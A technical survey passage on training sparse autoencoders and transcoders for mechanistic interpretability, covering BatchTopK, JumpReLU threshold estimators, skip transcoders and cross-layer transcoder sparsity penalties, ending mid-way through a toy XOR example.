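*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a variant that tracks the threshold during training as a running average with a decay of 0.999, so each new batch has a weight of 0.1%. This does not require a separate pass over the data.

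After the swap, L0 is no longer exactly k. It should stay close to k on text like the training data, but it can drift on other text because the threshold is fixed. All latents also share this threshold, even though the best cutoff may differ between them. This can be a bigger problem in a CLT, where one threshold may have to work for every layer.

#### Choosing k

A user who can set L0 still has to work out what it should be. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied this in *Sparse but Wrong* with artificial data built from 50 known, mutually perpendicular features, of which 11 were active on average. BatchTopK recovered the features at an L0 of 11, but at an L0 of 5 every latent mixed several of them.

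The mixing lowers the reconstruction loss. With L0 held at 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a hand-built SAE with the correct directions.

An example with two features shows why. Suppose feature A occurs alone on 40% of tokens and together with feature B on another 40%, always with strength 1, and only one latent may fire. If that latent writes only A, it misses B whenever the two occur together, so the average reconstruction error is 0.4. If it points along 0.6A + 0.4B instead, the error falls to about 0.15, but the latent no longer represents a single feature.

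An L0 that was too high also produced mixed latents, but many of the other latents were still correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concluded that most SAEs in use have too low an L0. They estimated the right L0 for one layer of Gemma 2 2B at 200 to 250, whereas most published SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100. These estimates are less certain than the toy result, because nobody knows the true features of a language model.

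### JumpReLU

With θ<sub>i</sub> as the learned threshold of latent i, the activation and the loss are

$$a_i = z_i\,H(z_i - \theta_i), \qquad \text{loss} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i H(z_i - \theta_i).$$

H is the step function, 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise, so the penalty is λ times the number of active latents. The forward pass treats each latent separately, so it needs no sorting, and a token's latents do not depend on the other tokens in its batch. Training and inference therefore use the same activation function. The user sets λ, and training determines the thresholds and L0.

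The JumpReLU thresholds are hard to train because a small change to one usually leaves the loss on a batch unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. L0 is hard to penalise directly for the same reason.

#### Deriving the straight-through estimator

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind solved this by looking at the average loss over all possible inputs, which changes smoothly with the threshold. The simplest case is again one latent whose decoder direction has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others, and whose encoder reads along the same direction.

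Raise its threshold from θ to θ + δ, where δ is very small. The latent switches off on tokens whose pre-activation lies between the two values. Their share of all tokens is p(θ)δ, where p is the probability density of the pre-activation. On each of these tokens:

- the penalty falls by λ, because one fewer latent is active;
- the squared error rises by θ², because the reconstruction loses a component of length θ.

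The gradient of the average loss is therefore

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]}{d\theta} = (\theta^2 - \lambda)\,p(\theta).$$

It is negative when θ is below √λ and positive when θ is above it, so gradient descent moves the threshold towards √λ. With λ = 1 this gives the threshold of 1 in the example.

The decoder directions of a real dictionary overlap, so the cost of losing a latent also depends on what the other latents have written. The general formula is

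$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]}{\partial\theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \,\big|\, z_i = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\,p_i(\theta_i).$$

The dot product measures how much error remains along the latent's decoder direction. In the perpendicular case, it is 0 when the latent is just on and θ when it is just off. The average is θ/2, so the formula gives θ² − λ as before.

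A training batch contains practically no token whose pre-activation equals the threshold exactly. The estimate therefore uses tokens that are close to it. With N tokens in the batch and a window of width ε centred on the threshold, it is

$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{\text{tokens with } |z_i - \theta_i| < \varepsilon/2} \big(2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) - \lambda\big).$$

In practice nobody has to program this sum. The forward pass uses the real step function, and the backward pass replaces its derivatives with

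$$\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial \theta_i} := -\frac{\theta_i}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \frac{\partial H(z_i - \theta_i)}{\partial \theta_i} := -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

inside the window, and with zero outside it. Ordinary backpropagation then produces the estimate above. A substitute derivative of this kind is called a straight-through estimator, and ε is its bandwidth. Other window shapes, such as a triangle or a bell curve, give similar results.

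#### Bandwidth

Widening the bandwidth ε makes the estimate of the threshold's gradient less noisy but more biased. Suppose the density of a latent's pre-activation is 0.1 near its threshold. In a batch of 4,096 tokens, a window of width 0.001 contains 0.4 tokens on average, so most batches give the threshold no gradient and the rest give it a very large one, because each token's contribution is multiplied by 1/ε. A window of width 0.1 contains about 41 tokens and gives a much steadier estimate.

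If the window is too wide, it includes tokens that a small change in the threshold would not affect. In the two-token example with thresholds of 1, no pre-activation is within 0.5 of its threshold, so a bandwidth of 1 or less gives no gradient at all. A bandwidth of 2 brings in the third latent's pre-activation of 0.3 on token 2. With λ = 1, its contribution is

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.3 - 1}{2 \times 2} = -0.1,$$

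which pushes the threshold up, although 1 is already the best value for a latent of this kind.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that a bandwidth of 0.001 worked well across models, layers and sites, with inputs scaled to a mean squared length of 1. They suspected that statistics offers more principled ways to choose the bandwidth.

#### How well it works

On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, JumpReLU SAEs with about 131,000 latents damaged the model's predictions no more than TopK SAEs at the same L0, and often slightly less. They also had no more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than TopK SAEs did. Five people rated 405 latents and found those of JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs about equally interpretable.

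How the thresholds are trained matters as much as the activation function. Like JumpReLU, the earlier method ProLU sets everything below a learned threshold to zero, but it uses a different substitute gradient. It did worse than TopK in Gao and colleagues' comparison.

One way to bring L0 closer to a chosen value is to penalise the distance from a target:

$$\lambda\left(\frac{\|a\|_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1\right)^2,$$

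where ‖a‖<sub>0</sub> is the number of active latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs this way too, using the same estimator. A penalty does not guarantee the target, however. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used it with a target of 256 and added random noise to the pre-activations. At the two highest noise levels L0 fell to 122 and 203, because the noise pushed pre-activations below their thresholds faster than the penalty could lower the thresholds. At another level it overshot by 30%. TopK and BatchTopK kept their L0 throughout. Normal training adds no such noise, so this is a stress test and not a typical result.

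Learned thresholds can also make training unstable. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a related dictionary, whose thresholds stay frozen for the first part of training, collapsed at one site. In the full-width runs, the collapse began a median of eight steps after the thresholds were unfrozen. Periodically resetting the thresholds of dead latents suppressed it.

### Two ways to train a JumpReLU

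In January 2025 Anthropic published a different recipe for the same activation function. It keeps the straight-through estimator but changes the penalty, the bandwidth and the parameters that the penalty can train:

| | Google DeepMind, July 2024 | Anthropic, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | λ times the number of active latents | Tanh of activation times decoder norm |
| What the penalty trains | The thresholds only | All parameters |
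| Bandwidth | 0.001 | 2 |
| Scale of the input vectors | Mean squared length of 1 | Average length of √n |
| Extra loss for inactive latents | No | Yes |

In DeepMind's version, the penalty depends on the pre-activations only through the step function, and the substitute derivative passes the penalty's gradient only to the threshold. Only the reconstruction loss therefore trains the encoder and decoder, as in TopK. If a latent fires too often, the penalty can raise its threshold but cannot change the direction it detects.

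In Anthropic's version, the penalty depends on the size of the activation, so its gradient also reaches the encoder weights and biases. It can therefore adjust the encoder so that the latent responds less to inputs that activate it only weakly. The penalty still hardly shrinks strong activations. Anthropic also learns the logarithm of each threshold, which keeps the threshold positive.

The two bandwidths are on different scales. For vectors with 2,500 entries, √n is 50, so a bandwidth of 2 on Anthropic's scale is roughly 0.04 on DeepMind's. That is still about 40 times as wide as 0.001, so many more tokens contribute to each threshold's gradient.

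#### Which version is easier to train

Chanin tried both versions in 2025 and found Anthropic's much easier to train. With DeepMind's, in his experience, changing the penalty coefficient hardly affected L0 for about the first billion tokens, and a successful run took about two billion. He never got it to work on toy data. With Anthropic's, the coefficient affected L0 without such long runs, and training also worked on toy models.

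In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU SAEs by Anthropic's method on the toy data with 50 features, varying the coefficient of the penalty. L0 stayed close to the true value of 11 over a wide range of coefficients, rather than falling steadily as the coefficient rose. If this happened in language models too, users would not need to know the right L0 in advance. This may not happen, because the toy features are perpendicular and much easier to separate than those of a real model.

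One test on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B used 16 latents to predict labels, such as the topic of a text. Anthropic's version of JumpReLU did about as well as BatchTopK at low L0 and much better at high L0.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that separate thresholds are part of the reason. In BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely, which a single cutoff cannot correct. In the JumpReLU SAEs, the thresholds varied more as L0 rose. Another possible reason they give is that JumpReLU can adjust its thresholds and encoder together, whereas BatchTopK's cutoff receives no gradient. BatchTopK's encoder biases varied much more between latents, perhaps to compensate. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

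The difficulty with DeepMind's version may come largely from its settings. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) trained it successfully on a larger artificial dataset with 16,384 features, using an initial threshold of 1 and a bandwidth of 1. The activations had 768 entries and an average length of 28, almost exactly √n, so the bandwidth was half of Anthropic's on the same scale and far wider than DeepMind's default. The L0 penalty can therefore work on toy data without a tanh penalty or a gradient to the encoder. It is still unclear which of Anthropic's changes helped most, because nobody has varied them one at a time.

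With these settings, DeepMind's version and BatchTopK performed nearly identically at an L0 of 20 and 25, both in reconstruction and in how well their latents matched the true features. To compare them at equal L0, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a controller that raised or lowered the JumpReLU penalty during training until L0 reached the target.

JumpReLU is still used for large releases. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it for a set of SAEs on the Qwen3 models, citing its slight advantage in earlier work and its record on Gemma models.

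### Deriving the activation functions from penalties

In October 2025, Zhu and colleagues showed that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK can all come from the same calculation with different penalties. It starts from the older form of dictionary learning, in which there is no encoder. For a fixed decoder, the task is to find the activations that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - (W_{dec}\,a + b_{dec})\|_2^2 + \lambda R(a),$$

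where R is a sparsity penalty. A standard method for such problems, the proximal gradient method, alternates between two steps. It first takes a gradient step on the reconstruction error, which gives a vector u. It then replaces u with the vector that best balances staying close to u against a low penalty:

$$\text{prox}_{\lambda R}(u) = \arg\min_{v}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|v - u\|_2^2 + \lambda R(v).$$

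Start from a = 0 and take one gradient step of size 1. The result is

$$u = W_{dec}^{\top}(x - b_{dec}),$$

a linear function of the input, just like an encoder's pre-activations. Zhu and colleagues replace the fixed weights in this expression with learned ones, which gives the usual encoder. The proximal step then plays the part of the activation function, and its form depends on the penalty:

| Penalty, with activations not allowed below zero | Best value for each entry | Activation function |
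|---|---|---|
| L1: the sum of the activations | Subtract λ, and set negative results to zero | ReLU with a shift of λ |
| L0: the number of active latents | Keep u<sub>i</sub> if it exceeds √(2λ), otherwise zero | JumpReLU with threshold √(2λ) |
| A limit of k active latents | Keep the k largest entries | TopK |

In the L0 case, keeping an entry u<sub>i</sub> at full size adds λ to the objective and setting it to zero adds u<sub>i</sub>²/2, so keeping it gives a lower objective when u<sub>i</sub> is above √(2λ). The straight-through derivation gave √λ because its squared error has no factor of ½. In the two-token example, λ = ½ in Zhu and colleagues' notation gives a threshold of 1, which keeps 5, 4, 3 and 2.

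JumpReLU and TopK avoid the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes because they limit the number of active latents (L0), which stays the same when an active latent's activation gets smaller but remains above zero.

Under the same account, if at most k latents can be active but activations may be negative, the best choice is to keep the k entries with the largest absolute values. Zhu and colleagues call this AbsTopK. As in a sign-aware gated SAE, one latent can then represent two opposites, such as male and female. In their tests on four language models, AbsTopK mostly had lower reconstruction error than TopK and JumpReLU. However, they set the JumpReLU thresholds by hand, so the comparison is weak evidence about JumpReLU with learned thresholds. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly extends JumpReLU to negative activations, with one learned threshold for positive values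 and another for negative ones.

The account only partly explains how trained SAEs behave. A single step from zero gives the exact answer only if the decoder directions are perpendicular and have length 1. In a dictionary with many more latents than dimensions, the directions must overlap, so the method would normally need many steps. A learned encoder can partly compensate for taking only one step, but the derivation does not establish by how much.

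The paper also treats λ, θ and k as given. It uses the same threshold for every latent, whereas a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each one. It does not cover BatchTopK. Limiting the total number of active latents in a batch, instead of the number on each token, would give BatchTopK's selection step, but not the fixed threshold that replaces that step at inference.

Most importantly, this account covers the forward pass but not how the thresholds are trained. ProLU and the DeepMind and Anthropic versions of JumpReLU all set pre-activations below a learned threshold to zero, but they differ in how well they reconstruct or how easily they train. These differences come from the substitute gradient, its bandwidth and which parameters receive it.

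## Training a transcoder for one MLP layer

A per-layer transcoder differs from an SAE only in its target, so it can use any of these sparsity rules unchanged. But some training settings, mainly the encoder's initial weights and the scaling of the data, make sense only when the input and target are the same vector.

### The first comparison with SAEs

Dunefsky and colleagues kept the ReLU and L1 penalty of the 2023 SAE recipe and changed only the error term. They expected a transcoder to do worse than an SAE because its task is harder.

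They trained eight SAEs and eight transcoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, each with a different λ. They then replaced the MLP's output with the output of each SAE or transcoder and measured the model's prediction loss. At a given L0, the two methods gave almost the same loss, with transcoders slightly ahead. Replacing this MLP's output with its dataset average did not raise the loss much, so the test could show only a small difference between the methods.

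Dunefsky and colleagues repeated the comparison on layer 15 of two larger models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. Transcoders again matched or beat SAEs, and the gap seemed to widen with model size. The SAEs may have been at a disadvantage, though, because the researchers tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used it for both methods.

The interpretability comparison used 50 random latents from a Pythia-410M transcoder and 50 from an SAE, and the evaluators did not know which latents came from which model. The SAE read the MLP's input, as the transcoder's encoder does, because a latent's firing depends only on its encoder.

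| Judgement | Transcoder | SAE on the MLP input |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |
| Interpretable, but fires on a single token whatever the context | 6 | 16 |

The difference between 41 and 38 could easily be due to chance. The difference in the last row is larger and suggests that the transcoder had more latents that respond to context, though these results come from only one layer of one model.

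Errors add up when transcoders replace several MLPs at once. Replacing all 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small raised the loss from 3.59 to 4.23. Keeping the original first and last MLPs, whose transcoders had the highest reconstruction errors, reduced the loss to 4.06.

A transcoder with a low average loss can also have a faulty latent. Dunefsky and colleagues tested a transcoder on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the model should predict a later year. They kept only the latents whose activations varied most across the prompts. Performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th latent, which raised the scores of all the year tokens about equally. Removing that latent improved performance.

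The L1 penalty has lasted longer in some transcoder work than in most SAE research. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) still gives the loss as squared error plus an L1 penalty.

### Starting the encoder

In an SAE, the encoder usually starts as the transpose of the decoder, so each latent begins by detecting the direction that it writes. In Anthropic's January 2025 recipe, the decoder's entries start as random numbers between −1/√n and 1/√n, and the encoder starts as

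$$W_{enc} = \frac{n}{m}\,W_{dec}^{\top}.$$

Each decoder entry has a variance of 1/(3n), so the product of the decoder and its transpose is close to m/(3n) times the identity matrix. If every latent were active, the SAE would therefore start with

$$W_{dec}W_{enc}\,x = \frac{n}{m}\,W_{dec}W_{dec}^{\top}x \approx \frac{x}{3},$$

which is a shrunken copy of its input. In practice only some latents fire, but they tend to be the ones whose directions are most present in the input, so the output still points roughly the right way.

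Anthropic initializes the encoder from the decoder's transpose only when the target is the input. A transcoder's target is the MLP's output, so its encoder's entries start as independent random numbers between −1/√m and 1/√m. The transpose would have the right shape, because an MLP's input and output have the same number of entries, but a latent's encoder and decoder directions need not be similar. For example, a latent may need to detect Copenhagen in the input and write Denmark to the output.

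Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, also dropped the transpose when they trained transcoders at Google DeepMind. They made one further change to their SAE set-up and stopped subtracting the decoder bias from the input. This doesn't limit what the encoder can compute, because

$$W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc} = W_{enc}\,x + (b_{enc} - W_{enc}\,b_{dec}),$$

and the encoder bias can make up the difference. It does affect training. In an SAE, the decoder bias tends towards a typical input, so subtracting it roughly centres the data. In a transcoder, it tends towards a typical MLP output. Subtracting that from the MLP's input would shift the pre-activations by an unrelated amount whenever the bias changed.

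With a random encoder and a random decoder, each latent begins by writing a direction that has nothing to do with the MLP's output. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) avoids this by starting the decoder at zero and its bias at the average MLP output. The transcoder then predicts the mean for every token. On each token, the first gradient for the decoder vector of latent i is

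$$-2\,a_i\,(y - \bar{y}),$$

where ȳ is the average output. Gradient descent therefore moves the vector towards whatever the MLP adds to its average output when latent i fires. The encoder's gradient passes through the decoder, so the encoder stays still for the first step and starts to learn once the decoder vectors are no longer zero.

This method does not combine with decoder vectors of fixed length 1, which DeepMind uses, because a zero vector has no direction to rescale.

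### Scaling the input and the target

Researchers rescale activations before training so that they can reuse settings such as λ and the bandwidth. Lieberum and colleagues note that raw activations can differ in length by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites. An SAE needs one scaling constant because its input is also its target. A transcoder's inputs and targets are separate sets of vectors, and their lengths can be very different.

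The target's scale determines how strong the sparsity penalty is. Suppose all decoder vectors have length 1 and the target vectors become 10 times shorter:

- The squared error falls by a factor of 100.
- An L1 penalty falls by a factor of 10, because the activations shrink along with the target.
- An L0 penalty stays the same, because the same number of latents are active.

To keep the same balance, λ has to fall by a factor of 10 under L1 and by a factor of 100 under L0. JumpReLU's thresholds and bandwidth also depend on the target's scale. If a latent's decoder vector has length 1, its activation equals the size of its contribution to the output, so the encoder has to produce pre-activations on that scale whatever the input's scale. A TopK transcoder is less sensitive to the target's scale because it has no λ, threshold or bandwidth to adjust.

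One solution is to divide the inputs by a constant C<sub>x</sub> and the targets by another constant C<sub>y</sub>, chosen so that both have the same average size. After training, the constants can go into the weights, so that the transcoder works directly on raw activations:

$$W_{enc}' = \frac{C_y}{C_x}\,W_{enc}, \qquad b_{enc}' = C_y\,b_{enc}, \qquad \theta' = C_y\,\theta, \qquad b_{dec}' = C_y\,b_{dec}.$$

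The decoder matrix stays the same. If the two constants are equal, the encoder matrix does too.

For DeepMind's 2024 transcoders, Lieberum and colleagues divided both the inputs and the targets by the same constant, the root mean square length of the inputs. Anthropic also sets its constant from the input and mentions no separate constant for the target. Normalising the targets separately is a sensible precaution, but it isn't an established part of either recipe.

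DeepMind's transcoders read the vector just after the normalisation step in front of the MLP. This step gives every token's vector the same length, √n, so DeepMind's choice of scaling gave every input a length of exactly 1. The researchers first moved the step's learned weights into the MLP, so anyone using the transcoders has to load the model with the same adjustment. The targets were not guaranteed to have a length of 1. A sweep over λ can correct for a penalty that is too strong or too weak, but the bandwidth stayed at 0.001, which DeepMind had chosen for SAEs whose inputs and targets both had a mean squared length of 1. Lieberum and colleagues do not test whether keeping this bandwidth affected their results.

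### JumpReLU transcoders in Gemma Scope

Lieberum and colleagues trained a transcoder for every MLP in Gemma 2 2B, using JumpReLU with an L0 penalty. They trained the transcoders the same way as their SAEs on MLP outputs, except for the starting weights, the decoder bias and the scaling of the target.

At the same L0, these transcoders damaged the model's predictions more than the SAEs did, the reverse of the result on GPT-2 small. Lieberum and colleagues offer four possible explanations:

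- Transcoders may not work as well as SAEs on larger models or newer architectures. Gemma 2's MLPs are gated, which means they multiply two transformed copies of the input together. GPT-2's are not.
- JumpReLU may help SAEs more than it helps transcoders.
- One of the two implementations may contain an error.
- Other changes to training since 2023 may have helped SAEs more. For example, Dunefsky and colleagues used no method to prevent dead latents.

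The two studies differ in too many ways to choose among these explanations. But in each study, the method that performed better was the one for which the researchers had tuned their settings. Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate on transcoders and reused it for SAEs, while DeepMind developed its settings on SAEs and reused them for transcoders. This could explain at least part of the reversal.

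The SAE also has an advantage in this test because its input is the true MLP output. A transcoder that scores slightly worse may still be more useful for understanding how the MLP produced that output.

### The affine skip connection

The most important later change was to the transcoder's architecture. A skip transcoder adds a learned linear map from the input straight to the output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{dec}\,a + b_{dec} + W_{skip}\,x.$$

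The skip connection's linear term and the decoder bias together form an affine function of the input, which is why it is called an affine skip connection. It models the linear part of the MLP's behavior, so the latents do not have to represent that part.

A one-dimensional example shows what this saves. Suppose an MLP computes

$$y = 0.5x + 2\max(x - 3,\, 0),$$

and x is above 3 on 5% of tokens. Without a skip connection, a ReLU transcoder can reproduce this with two latents and a bias:

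$$\hat{y} = 1.5 - 0.5\max(3 - x,\, 0) + 2.5\max(x - 3,\, 0).$$

One of the two latents is active on almost every token, so L0 is 1. With a skip weight of 0.5, a single latent that computes max(x − 3, 0) is enough, and L0 falls to 0.05. That latent is also easier to interpret, because it fires only when the MLP does something unusual.

The saving can be much larger in a real model. As long as the same latents are active, a transcoder without a skip connection computes a linear function of its input plus a constant. The rank of that linear function, which is the number of independent directions in which the output can vary, is at most the number of active latents. A transcoder with 32 active latents therefore cannot exactly reproduce a linear map of rank 100, however many latents its dictionary contains. A skip connection can reproduce that map without any active latents.

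The extra matrix has n² weights, while the encoder and decoder have 2mn between them, so with 16 times as many latents as dimensions (m = 16n), it adds about 3% to the weight count.

#### TopK skip transcoders

*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (January 2025) trains a TopK skip transcoder on the sixth layer of Pythia 160M. The loss is only the squared error and omits the auxiliary loss that TopK SAEs normally use to reduce dead latents. The skip matrix and the decoder both start at zero, so the transcoder begins by predicting the average output. The paper also trains an SAE on the residual stream for comparison, under the same conditions but without a skip connection.

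In these experiments, the skip connection improved the approximation of the MLP without lowering the latents' interpretability scores. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) describes earlier work in which transcoders sometimes reconstructed worse than SAEs, and a skip connection fixed this. In that work, transcoders with and without the skip connection also had higher average interpretability scores than SAEs. The paper therefore focuses on skip transcoders when testing latents that can only be on or off.

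#### JumpReLU skip transcoders

In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues combined the skip connection with JumpReLU. They trained transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, ranging from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with and without a skip connection for each configuration.

| | Lieberum and colleagues | *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* | McDougall and colleagues |
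|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity rule | JumpReLU with an L0 penalty | TopK, k = 32 | JumpReLU with a penalty around a target L0 |
| Settings shared with the SAEs | Bandwidth of 0.001, learning rate of 7 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, decoder vectors of length 1 | 8 billion training tokens, Adam, batches of 64 sequences | Bandwidth of 0.001, learning rate of 7 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, decoder vectors of length 1 |
| Changes for transcoders | No transpose, no subtraction of the decoder bias, target scaled by the input's constant | Skip connection | Skip connection in half of the configurations |

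McDougall and colleagues list the transposed encoder and subtracting the decoder bias among their general settings, and mention no exception for transcoders. But they also write that they mostly followed the 2024 methods, so the earlier exceptions may still apply.

### How much the skip connection helps

McDougall and colleagues found that skip connections lowered FVU at a given L0, both for per-layer transcoders and for CLTs. They show this as curves and do not state an average improvement. In their CLTs, each skip connection runs from a layer's MLP input to the same layer's MLP output, so only the latents can write to later layers.

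Part of this improvement arises because L0 counts only active latents, so the skip connection can contribute a lot to the reconstruction without increasing L0. The difference in FVU between transcoders with and without a skip connection at the same L0 therefore doesn't reflect only the quality of their latents.

Whether this is a fair exchange depends on how well researchers can account for the skip connection when they trace a computation. Take a latent i in layer 1 and a latent j in layer 3. Leaving normalisation factors aside, the contribution of i to the pre-activation of j at the same token, including the path through the skip connection in layer 2, is

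$$a_i\,\big(d_i \cdot e_j + (W_{skip}^{2}\,d_i) \cdot e_j\big),$$

where the 2 marks the layer. This is still the activation multiplied by a number that stays fixed after training, so the effect is easy to calculate. But the skip matrix is dense, and the calculation does not divide the linear part of the MLP into separate concepts.

McDougall and colleagues argue that the trade-off is worthwhile. One concept can appear as separate latents in several layers because an MLP has passed it on in rotated or rescaled form. They think a linear map describes that step more faithfully than a new set of latents does, and they expect it to give cleaner attributions because the decoder can then mainly represent what the MLP adds.

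They also compared attribution graphs on Gemma 3 1B for the prompt "The National Data Authority (N", counting the latents needed to reach a given share of the total influence on the prediction. Skip connections reduced this count for both per-layer transcoders and CLTs. This count measures the size of the explanation more directly than FVU does, but the result comes from a single prompt.

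## Charging a latent that writes to several layers

When a latent writes to several layers, a norm-weighted penalty has to combine the lengths of its decoder vectors into one number. Anthropic's researchers added the lengths in their October 2024 crosscoders, but in their March 2025 CLTs they concatenated the vectors and took the length of the result.

### The sum and the joint norm

Let d<sub>i</sub><sup>s</sup> be the vector that latent i writes to layer s. The two rules are

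$$N_i^{sum} = \sum_s \|d_i^s\|_2, \qquad N_i^{joint} = \sqrt{\sum_s \|d_i^s\|_2^2}.$$

The sum of a latent's decoder norms across layers equals its joint norm, the norm of its concatenated decoder vectors, if the latent writes to only one layer. The two differ most when it writes equally to all layers. For example, if a latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of 16 layers, the sum of its norms is 16 and its joint norm is √16 = 4.

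The rules also treat weak writes differently. Suppose a latent writes a vector of length 1 to its main layer and one of length 0.1 to another layer. Removing the short vector lowers the sum by 0.1 but the joint norm by only 0.005. The derivatives with respect to the length of one vector explain why:

$$\frac{\partial N_i^{sum}}{\partial \|d_i^s\|} = 1, \qquad \frac{\partial N_i^{joint}}{\partial \|d_i^s\|} = \frac{\|d_i^s\|}{N_i^{joint}}.$$

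A penalty on the sum of decoder norms pushes each vector toward zero equally hard however short the vector gets, so training can shrink it all the way to zero, just as an L1 penalty does with weak activations. With the joint norm, the push weakens as the vector shrinks, so short vectors tend to stay above zero in length.

Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum for their crosscoders for two reasons:

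- **Comparable losses.** Suppose 16 SAEs each use one latent of length 1 for the same concept. A single crosscoder latent that replaces all of them incurs the same penalty under the sum, but only a quarter of it under the joint norm. With the joint norm, the crosscoder's loss would be lower even if it reconstructed nothing better.
- **Specific latents.** In comparisons of two models, the sum gave a mix of shared and model-specific latents, while the joint norm tended to give only shared ones. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, report the same difference.

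The joint norm, however, gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the total number of active latents. Lindsey and colleagues suggest it for uses where neither of their reasons for avoiding it matters. Attribution graphs fit that description fairly well, because each latent is one node in the graph however many layers it writes to.

Using the sum let Lindsey and colleagues compare an acausal crosscoder on an 18-layer model with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss. But when training used a lot of compute, the crosscoder needed about twice as much as the SAEs to reach the same loss. It had a far better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of latents active anywhere in the model, because a concept that persists through many layers counts once instead of once per layer.

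Neither rule depends on which layers a crosscoder latent reads from. *fmxcoders* (2026) found that decoder norms in standard crosscoders are spread evenly across layers, but that on average only one or two layers effectively drive each latent's activation. A latent whose decoder norms suggest that it spans the whole model may therefore depend on only a few layers.

### What a tanh does to the difference

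Ameisen and colleagues put the joint norm inside the tanh penalty:

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_i \tanh\big(c\, a_i^{\ell}\, N_i^{joint}\big).$$

The table below compares the two rules under L1 and tanh. It assumes an activation of 0.1, decoder vectors of length 1, λ = 1 and c = 4 (the value in Anthropic's January 2025 recipe). The figures are a worked example and do not come from any of the papers.

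| Arrangement | L1, sum | L1, joint norm | Tanh, sum | Tanh, joint norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent writing to 1 layer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| One latent writing to 16 layers | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 16 latents writing to 1 layer each | 1.6 | 1.6 | 6.08 | 6.08 |

Under L1 with the sum of per-layer norms, one latent that writes to 16 layers gets the same penalty as 16 separate latents. Inside a tanh, it gets about a sixth of the penalty of 16 separate latents, because the penalty for a single latent can't exceed 1. Switching from the joint norm to the sum only raises its penalty from 0.92 to 1.00. Once the tanh has levelled off, writing to more layers adds little to the penalty under either rule.

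The choice between the joint norm and the sum still matters for very weak latents. At an activation of 0.01, one latent that writes to 16 layers has a penalty of 0.16 under the joint norm and 0.56 under the sum, compared with a total of 0.64 for 16 separate latents. But most useful latents are probably much stronger than this. If vectors with n entries have an average length of √n, a vector with 2,500 entries has a length of about 50. If 100 perpendicular latents of equal size made up that vector, each would contribute a length of 5. Even a latent that writes to only one layer would then have a penalty of tanh(4 × 5), which is practically 1.

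Applying the tanh to each layer's norm separately, and adding afterwards, would restore the balance:

$$\lambda \sum_i \sum_s \tanh\big(c\, a_i\, \|d_i^s\|_2\big).$$

In the example, one latent that writes to 16 layers would then have a penalty of 6.08, the same as 16 separate latents. However, the penalty would no longer favour using one latent for a concept that the model actually repeats over many layers, which is the main reason to train a CLT.

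Methods that limit L0 directly do not penalize a latent for writing to additional layers. TopK, BatchTopK and a penalty on L0 all count an active latent once, whether it writes to one layer or to 36.

### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, argue that a CLT can misrepresent how the model works when writing to more layers adds little to a latent's sparsity penalty. Suppose concept A in one layer produces concept B, and a later layer uses B to produce concept C. A CLT latent that detects A can write both B and C directly. The CLT then doesn't need a separate latent to read B and write C, and the reconstruction may be just as good. But the attribution graph shows A causing C directly and leaves out the role of B.

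Lange and colleagues argue that such shortcuts can have the lower loss because extra decoder vectors add so little to the penalty, even though a shallow network usually needs more units than a deep one to compute the same function, which might be expected to make shortcuts rare.

They tested the idea on a small model that they built by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. The model computes

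$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

from four inputs, each +1 or −1. XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The model has two MLP layers with residual connections and no attention:

1. Four neurons in the first layer compute e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1) and h = ReLU(d − c − 1). One of e and f is 1 if a and b differ, and both are 0 otherwise. The same goes for g and h with c and d.
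2. One neuron in the second layer computes ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both XORs are true.

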